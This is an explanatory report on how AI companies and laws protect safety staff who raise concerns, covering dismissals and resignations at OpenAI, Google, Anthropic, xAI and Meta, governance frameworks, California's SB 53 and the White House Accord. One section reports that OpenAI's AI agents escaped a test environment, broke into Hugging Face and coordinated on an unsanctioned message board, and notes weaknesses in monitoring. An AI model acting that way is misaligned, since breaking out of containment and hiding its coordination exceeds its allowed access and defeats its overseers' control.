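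The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has surveyed staff at the leading AI companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most respondents to one of its surveys did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Protection from dismissal would not resolve that doubt, but it would make giving a mistaken warning less risky for them.

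In interviews for the same organisation, some insiders said they distrusted official channels. *Call on AI Companies* reports that one expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few interviews cannot show how common this view is, but it matches what auditors and compliance officers reported about exclusion and changed roles.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may also censor themselves when outside reviewers interview them, because they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a launch. It suggests anonymous surveys as one remedy.

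The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed such a survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff could use. The organisation has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

The survey does not record internet addresses, and respondents need not name their employer. It includes trivial questions that only people working at these companies should be able to answer, to exclude impostors. The anonymity should encourage frank answers, but if many respondents leave out their employer, researchers will not be able to tell whether staff speak up more at companies with stronger protection. An AI company that changed its dismissal rules could learn more by having an outside body ask its safety staff the same anonymous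 questions before and after the change.

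## Dismissals and departures of safety staff at AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Around the start of October the company dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two researchers who had worked on its investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs. Both sides have argued their case in public, so the dismissals are unusually well documented.

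### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had asked the outside evaluator METR to examine the break-in. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Two METR employees worked on OpenAI's premises over six days with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for METR from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the break-in over several days on an unsanctioned message board. METR marked where OpenAI had removed information that mattered to the report's conclusions, and said OpenAI had removed no other such information.

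On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. A month later the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

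On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. They denied leaking to The Information or doing anything improper with METR. According to Chan's report on the letter, Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three urged OpenAI to honour those commitments and its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access.

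Korbak, Wang and Balesni each gave a different account of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company had objected, only orally, to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

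OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not say publicly what the information was or who received it.

More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model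 designs and that the three deny wrongdoing.

The Signal chats make a breach of policy more plausible, but they do not show that anyone leaked a secret. Greenblatt had worked inside OpenAI on the METR investigation, so the company had trusted him with some confidential material, though that did not entitle him to the rest. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could clear the sender. Even a proven breach would not explain why the company looked for one. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's staff have discussed work on an unapproved app. If the company searches the phones of three people it already wants to dismiss, it has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one breach (1 minus 0.6 cubed).

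OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. No outside body appears to have published a finding on whether the three broke the rules, or whether OpenAI enforces the same rules against staff who have not raised safety concerns.

### Google's ethical AI team

An earlier dispute at Google also involved unwelcome research and alleged breaches of security policy. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from text on the web. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

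Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said that if she got no answer, she would agree a leaving date with Google. She also emailed colleagues to criticise how the company treated women and minority staff. In December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work, including work on making models more efficient.

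Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had reportedly used a script to search messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about Gebru's dismissal.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models. Researchers who stayed at Google faced subtler pressure. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" but said this did not mean hiding real challenges.

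### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time in safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman a few months earlier. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the allegedly leaked information was.

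Aschenbrenner later gave his own account of his firing, which the blogger thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*. He said that he wrote a memo describing OpenAI's cybersecurity as very poor and shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it. According to him, the company then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a document that contained nothing confidential. He also said the company told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

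In July 2024, three months after the dismissal, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. Executives had told the staff and the board about the breach, but not the public.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led Superalignment, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for such systems, left, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Brundage said that the company reviewed its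 publications so closely that it was hard to write about everything he thought important.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and to keep the agreements secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then dropped the condition and released most former employees from the agreements.

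In the simple model of reporting, an overseer who resigns no longer has a job to lose, so L should fall to almost nothing. The agreements kept it high. They also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of an agreement or because there was nothing to report. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

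### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. Their fourth and most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

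Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. They could answer that the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about prevented them from saying more. Still, readers could not judge how serious the undisclosed risks were, or whether there were any.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, sympathised with the letter's aims but thought the fourth request was a serious mistake because it would let safety staff decide for themselves when to release secrets, some of which could be dangerous. Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety colleagues to meetings if those colleagues might publicly attack the launch afterwards. Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards leads to much the same prediction. The 2026 dismissals show how hard it is in practice to draw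 a line between acceptable and unacceptable disclosure, because Korbak's job was to give an outsider information, and the dispute is about how Korbak did it.

### Exits in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI lost more researchers over the next two years. Tom Cunningham left its economic research team in 2025 and suggested that the company was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted OpenAI, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Andrea Vallone, who worked on protecting the mental health of users attached to ChatGPT, also left. Two people familiar with her departure said the company had given her an "impossible" mission.

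In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The following month OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had promoted the company's stated mission among staff and the public. It gave the team's leader, Achiam, the title of chief futurist. By August, Achiam, head of safety Johannes Heidecke and ethics lead Chloé Bakalar had all left. TNW reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the preparedness team for about five months, stayed to study AI systems that improve themselves.

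Three members of a small safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, including head of product safety Vincent Stark, announced their departures around the start of January 2026. The company was then facing an outcry because its chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. None of the three publicly gave a reason for leaving, so the timing at most suggests a connection.

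Anthropic's best-known departures were resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left in February 2026. In a public letter, he said that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular suppressed finding. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies in online posts of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw the posts.

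Coxon had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not an overseer. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his warning with getting three senators who had disagreed about AI to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October.

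Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to product work. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the group that reviewed its products for risks, saying that automated checks could do more of the work. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging app WhatsApp, sued the company. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that Meta had retaliated against him for saying so. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. Baig's job was similar to a safety tester's, though the case concerns a messaging app rather than an AI model.

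The main recent dispute at Google DeepMind was about publishing research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its review of papers before publication, and that some researchers found it harder to publish work that made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company said it did not block papers about security weaknesses.

### The cases side by side

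| Person and role | How they left | Company's reason | Person's reason | Bad news at issue | Did it come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, co-lead of ethical AI, Google, 2020 | Disputed | Accepted a resignation | Fired over the paper and an email to colleagues | Harms of large language models | Yes, in the published paper |
| Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of ethical AI, Google, 2021 | Dismissed | Took confidential files | Raised concerns about inequity and Gebru's dismissal | Treatment of Gebru | Yes, through both researchers |
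| Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety researcher, OpenAI, 2024 | Dismissed | Leaked information | Sent a memo to the board | Weak cybersecurity | Partly, through the press |
| Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment, OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | None | Safety came second to products | Too little computing power for safety | Yes, in Leike's own posts |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | None | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Careless preparation for powerful AI | Partly, in interviews and the open letter |
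| Tom Cunningham, economist, OpenAI, 2025 | Resigned | None | Research was becoming promotion | Unwelcome economic findings | Unclear |
| Attaullah Baig, head of WhatsApp security, Meta, 2025 | Dismissed | Poor performance | Retaliation for security reports | Access to users' data | Yes, as an allegation in a lawsuit |
| Ryan Beiermeister, head of product policy, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed | Discrimination | Denied the allegation | Dangers of an adult mode | Yes, through the press |
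| Vincent Stark and two colleagues, safety staff, xAI, 2026 | Left | None | None given | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards lead, Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned | None | Values did not govern actions | No specific finding | Not applicable |
| Jacob Coxon, pre-training researcher, Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned | None | Alarm at the race to build powerful AI | Staff fear that AI could kill everyone | Yes, in Coxon's own posts |
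| Tomek Korbak, researcher and METR contact, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed | Mishandled information | Told it was how he dealt with METR | The Hugging Face hack and weak monitoring | Yes, in METR's reports |
| Mikita Balesni, safety researcher, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed | Mishandled information | Put safety before company interests | Risk of losing the ability to monitor models | Yes, through the press and the letter |
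| Jasmine Wang, safety programme manager, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissed | Mishandled information | Told it was access to an executive's email | The letter's concerns about monitoring and audits | Yes, in the letter |

People often use these cases to support three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that companies removed staff for reporting bad news, that the staff who stayed raised fewer concerns, and that risks went unreported.

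### Did companies remove people for bad news?

Only the dismissals bear directly on whether overseers who can be removed suppress bad news, and most of the departures were not dismissals. Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI struggled to get computing power is relevant only if denying a team resources counts as removing it.

Gebru's case has the firmest evidence, because Google openly objected to the paper. The remaining dispute is over whether Google objected to the paper's quality or its message, and whether the email and the conditions Gebru set would have ended the job anyway. Aschenbrenner's claim is more damaging to OpenAI, because the memo went to the directors who were supposed to oversee the company. But the only evidence that the memo caused the dismissal is Aschenbrenner's account of a private conversation, and OpenAI contradicts that account.

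In the 2026 case, OpenAI had no obvious reason to punish Korbak for METR's investigation, since it had invited METR in and the findings were already public. A dispute over future decisions seems more plausible. The Journal's report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), says the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That work could delay or restrict new models, and it would give an honest researcher frequent chances to break a confidentiality rule.

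Companies gave mishandled information as the reason for dismissing Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. This may be a convenient excuse, because executives can investigate almost anyone for it and then withhold the details as confidential. But safety staff see many secrets and talk to many outsiders, so they would probably commit more real breaches than most employees even at a company that welcomed bad news. The best way to tell whether a dismissal was a pretext would be to compare how the company treated other staff who did the same things. OpenAI could let an outside lawyer make that comparison without revealing any secrets.

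### Did the people who stayed become quieter?

The 2026 letter claims that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made current employees "afraid to speak". Wang described the message to employees as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Former colleagues are well placed to hear such fears, but they had a dispute with the company. Nobody has published a count of internal warnings before and after the dismissals.

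The signatures on the 2024 letter provide a little independent evidence. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while the one current Google DeepMind employee used his name. Four people are too few to represent a company's staff, and they signed when the dispute over the non-disparagement agreements was still recent.

Sometimes people speak up more after a colleague leaves. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest after Gebru left. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon when he resigned. Anthropic hadn't dismissed Coxon, so agreeing with him may have seemed fairly safe. A protest also doesn't show that people are still candid in their work. An engineer might sign a petition with thousands of others and still soften the next test result they have to report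 under their name alone.

Google's instructions on tone are better evidence of pressure on staff who remained, because Reuters saw what managers had written. But the instructions were part of a policy that predated Gebru's departure, which means that her dismissal cannot have caused the policy and that a company can make its researchers quieter without removing any of them.

### Did risks go unreported?

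The table is a poor guide to suppressed risks because in most of these cases the bad news eventually came out, which is largely how anyone knows about them. Testers who report a danger and get a fair hearing don't make the news, nor do testers who read about Korbak and delete a paragraph from their report, so the public cases cannot show which is more common.

A few facts stayed inside a company for a long time before becoming public. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India in late 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The public learned of the 2023 hack more than a year after it happened. In November 2026, Reuters cited five people familiar with OpenAI in reporting that employees had raised concerns before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022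 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

The board knew about the 2023 hack, so executives withheld the news from the public but not from the people responsible for the company. The employees who spoke up before ChatGPT's launch were also candid. The test in India is more worrying because the safety board should have decided before the test began, although nothing suggests that an overseer kept quiet for fear of dismissal.

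People who leave can speak more freely than those who stay, which helps bring facts to light, but relying on their accounts also biases the record. Some join competitors, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, or become known for their warnings, and what they know about the company soon goes out of date. Resignations are also more visible than ordinary staff turnover. If a quarter of a company's researchers leave in a normal year, a safety team of 30 will lose seven or eight people without any dispute. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its safety staff within several months, which would be well above that rate, but he did not compare it with turnover elsewhere in the company.

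Companies have also published bad news about themselves, so they don't suppress every unwelcome finding. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and in August 2026 it slowed its next model after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a level the company called critical. METR's *Updates* lists two outside reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk report, published that October and November.

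A disclosure is better evidence of candor when the company could have kept the problem secret. Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in and gone public, so OpenAI had less to gain by hiding it. Outsiders could not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR and Redwood Research tested for three weeks before the dismissals. METR published those weaknesses on 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals became public. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its current systems, but METR had not verified the fixes.

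## What AI companies and the law now guarantee to safety staff

OpenAI's strongest written guarantees cover a committee of directors, not researchers like the three it dismissed in 2026. The guarantees date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public mission as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change after OpenAI accepted their conditions.

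### OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' returns.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Sam Altman left in 2024, is part of the nonprofit. It can halt a release even if the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

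Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, reports that Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback.

These conditions protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. The memorandum does not list grounds for removing a member or the chair, so the decision presumably rests with the nonprofit's board. OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds a duty to give notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". If the board replaced a stubborn chair with a compliant one, the committee's authority would not change, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to notify either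 state first.

The nonprofit's board also overlaps heavily with the board of the company it controls. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that every member except Kolter sat on both. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI at the US government's standards agency. He also joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

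The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. The members therefore depend on the company's employees to tell them what is wrong, so a director who is hard to intimidate is little help if testers are afraid to report problems.

Those testers' findings go first to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Altman in a September letter when the committee had learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Neither answer appears to be public.

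The memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, which could arguably include dismissing a safety researcher. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, among others. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right, and nothing public suggests that the committee approves dismissals.

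### The other companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not specify who appoints and dismisses the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024, the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but also has a large stake in the company's success, which can discourage reporting bad news, as in Levitt and Snyder's model.

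Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company who can elect a majority of its directors. By Anthropic's account, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, so executives cannot replace them. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees also have only indirect influence over a tester's job. They choose the directors, who choose the chief executive, who runs the company that employs the tester.

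The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assign reviews to internal bodies such as an AGI Safety Council, but do not specify how members can be removed. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* leaves launch decisions to the company's leaders and creates no protected overseer. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* states that employees have whistleblower protections when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This covers few of a tester's usual findings, because most concern what a model might do later.

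Boards are also a less dependable protection for overseers at these three companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders together control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Musk controls SpaceX. These shareholders could remove independent directors who defended an overseer against them.

### How the written policies scored

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework scored zero if it did not mention a practice, 25 per cent if it gave limited information, 50 per cent if it described the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. A statement that the company "may consider" something scored lower than a promise to do it.

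The risk governance score combines decision-making, internal advice and challenge (people whose job is to question a decision), audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The table gives this score for the five companies discussed here and shows whether each has an executive risk officer, which is one of the criteria.

| Company | Risk governance | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|
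| Anthropic | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". They calculated that a company which copied the best governance practices among the twelve companies would score 75 per cent for governance. The gap between this score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, such as risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. If so, technical difficulty does not explain why so few companies have promised an independent risk officer or auditor.

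One researcher assigned the initial governance scores and two others checked them. They published their reasons for each score, which is useful because the line between 25 and 50 per cent is a matter of judgement. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. G42 came second for governance with 38 per cent, so readers may want to check its scores especially carefully.

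OpenAI's score does not count the attorneys general's conditions because they are not in its framework. The researchers also cite xAI for not keeping a promise, since it released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the researchers had scored.

A high score does not mean that an overseer's job is safe. The researchers checked whether a company had a practice, not how good the practice was. They note that a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor with too little independence. Anthropic earned 75 per cent for describing its risk officer in detail, although its policy has no rule on dismissing that officer.

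### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and includes whistleblower protections. These apply at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety testers, but it may not include an engineer who trains models and notices a danger. The protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators.

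The law protects employees who report that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

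The second kind may be more useful to testers. Suppose a tester finds that a model gave a novice some help with a dangerous virus, but cannot tell how much the help would matter. The company could argue that this is not yet a specific and substantial danger. But if the company's published framework promised a further test in such cases and a manager cancelled it, the tester can report a breach of the framework, which is a breach of the Act, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

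SB 53 covers disclosures only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It excludes journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, which is a serious gap for staff who work with evaluators as part of their job, as Korbak did.

Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also let these employees report anonymously. They must give the person who made the report a monthly update and inform directors and officers at least every quarter, leaving out any accused of wrongdoing. An anonymous report can reach directors without an executive filtering it, although in a team of five the executive may guess who wrote it.

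California can fine a large company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to choose carefully what they put in it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and kept its older *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its internal practice. The fine probably does not apply to promises that appear only in the older document. According to Not For Private Gain, one such promise is that the Safety Advisory Group will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

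### A remedy is not a bar

SB 53 gives dismissed employees a remedy, but companies can still dismiss safety testers at will. A dismissed tester has to go to court and show that a protected report contributed to the decision. If the tester shows this, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway.

That is easier for the tester than proving the employer's true motive alone, but it still leaves the tester out of work during the case. Suppose a dismissal costs the tester $400,000, and the tester has an even chance of recovering it all in court. The expected loss, L in the simple model of reporting, falls to $200,000, not counting legal costs and the years of waiting. If the case takes 18 months and the company releases a model every three months, the company will release six models without that tester's work.

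A bar on dismissal, such as for-cause protection, works earlier, because a tester the company has no listed reason to dismiss stays and tests the next model. Lisa Cook had this kind of protection and kept her seat at the Federal Reserve during her case, but the inspectors general Trump illegally dismissed did not get their posts back.

SB 53 goes a little way towards barring dismissal. A court can order temporary relief before it decides the case, which could include returning a tester to work, and it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. But the tester must first persuade the judge that retaliation is likely, and the company can still dismiss the tester for unrelated conduct, such as breaching confidentiality rules.

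### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York rely instead on the state's general labour law, which covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. This law, also a remedy, protects more people than SB 53 does, though it was not written with AI in mind.

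In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An audit doesn't protect a tester's job, but a tester may be safer reporting a bad result if an auditor is likely to find it anyway. That depends on the auditor being candid too, and Gujarat's pollution auditors often were not when the plants they audited hired them.

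The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also shifts the burden of proof further than California does, so a tester in Paris or Dublin may have a stronger case than one doing the same work in San Francisco. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons.

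The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with safety staff. Signatories are expected to give people who assess risks enough independence, and not to retaliate against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities. The code's examples of retaliation include dismissal and negative evaluations like those given to two of Boeing's certification engineers. The code does not list permitted grounds for dismissal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

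The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems, breaches of federal law or dangers to the public, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law, and even if it did, the remedies it adds would come only after dismissal. Senator Richard Blumenthal is promoting a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits.

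### The White House Accord

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it sets out four layers of control:

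1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

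The second layer resembles an internal audit function, and the fourth would give that team a reporting line to directors. If the companies carry out both, they will provide more independent checking than most of their frameworks promised a year earlier.

But none of the accord's four layers includes a rule on who may appoint, pay or remove the internal team or the outside auditor. The closest is the commitment to "empower" the team, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A chief executive could set up the team in December, have it report to the board, and replace its head in February without breaking any of these commitments.

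*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

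A company with no suitable team has less than four weeks to create one, so some may give the job to people who already work on safety. Those people would be checking controls that they or their close colleagues built.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, but according to the text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, a member of the new team who loses their job over an unwelcome finding cannot sue under the accord and will have to rely on state law.

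### Protection post by post

The table compares the main overseers. The last column leaves out the laws against retaliation that protect employees in general.

| Overseer | Who can remove them | Protection beyond general anti-retaliation law |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Must be independent of the company's board; states get notice of some changes; no list of grounds for removal |
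| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not specified; the chief executive or a delegate appoints and can reappoint | One-year terms, with no rule against early removal |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | No published rule on dismissal |
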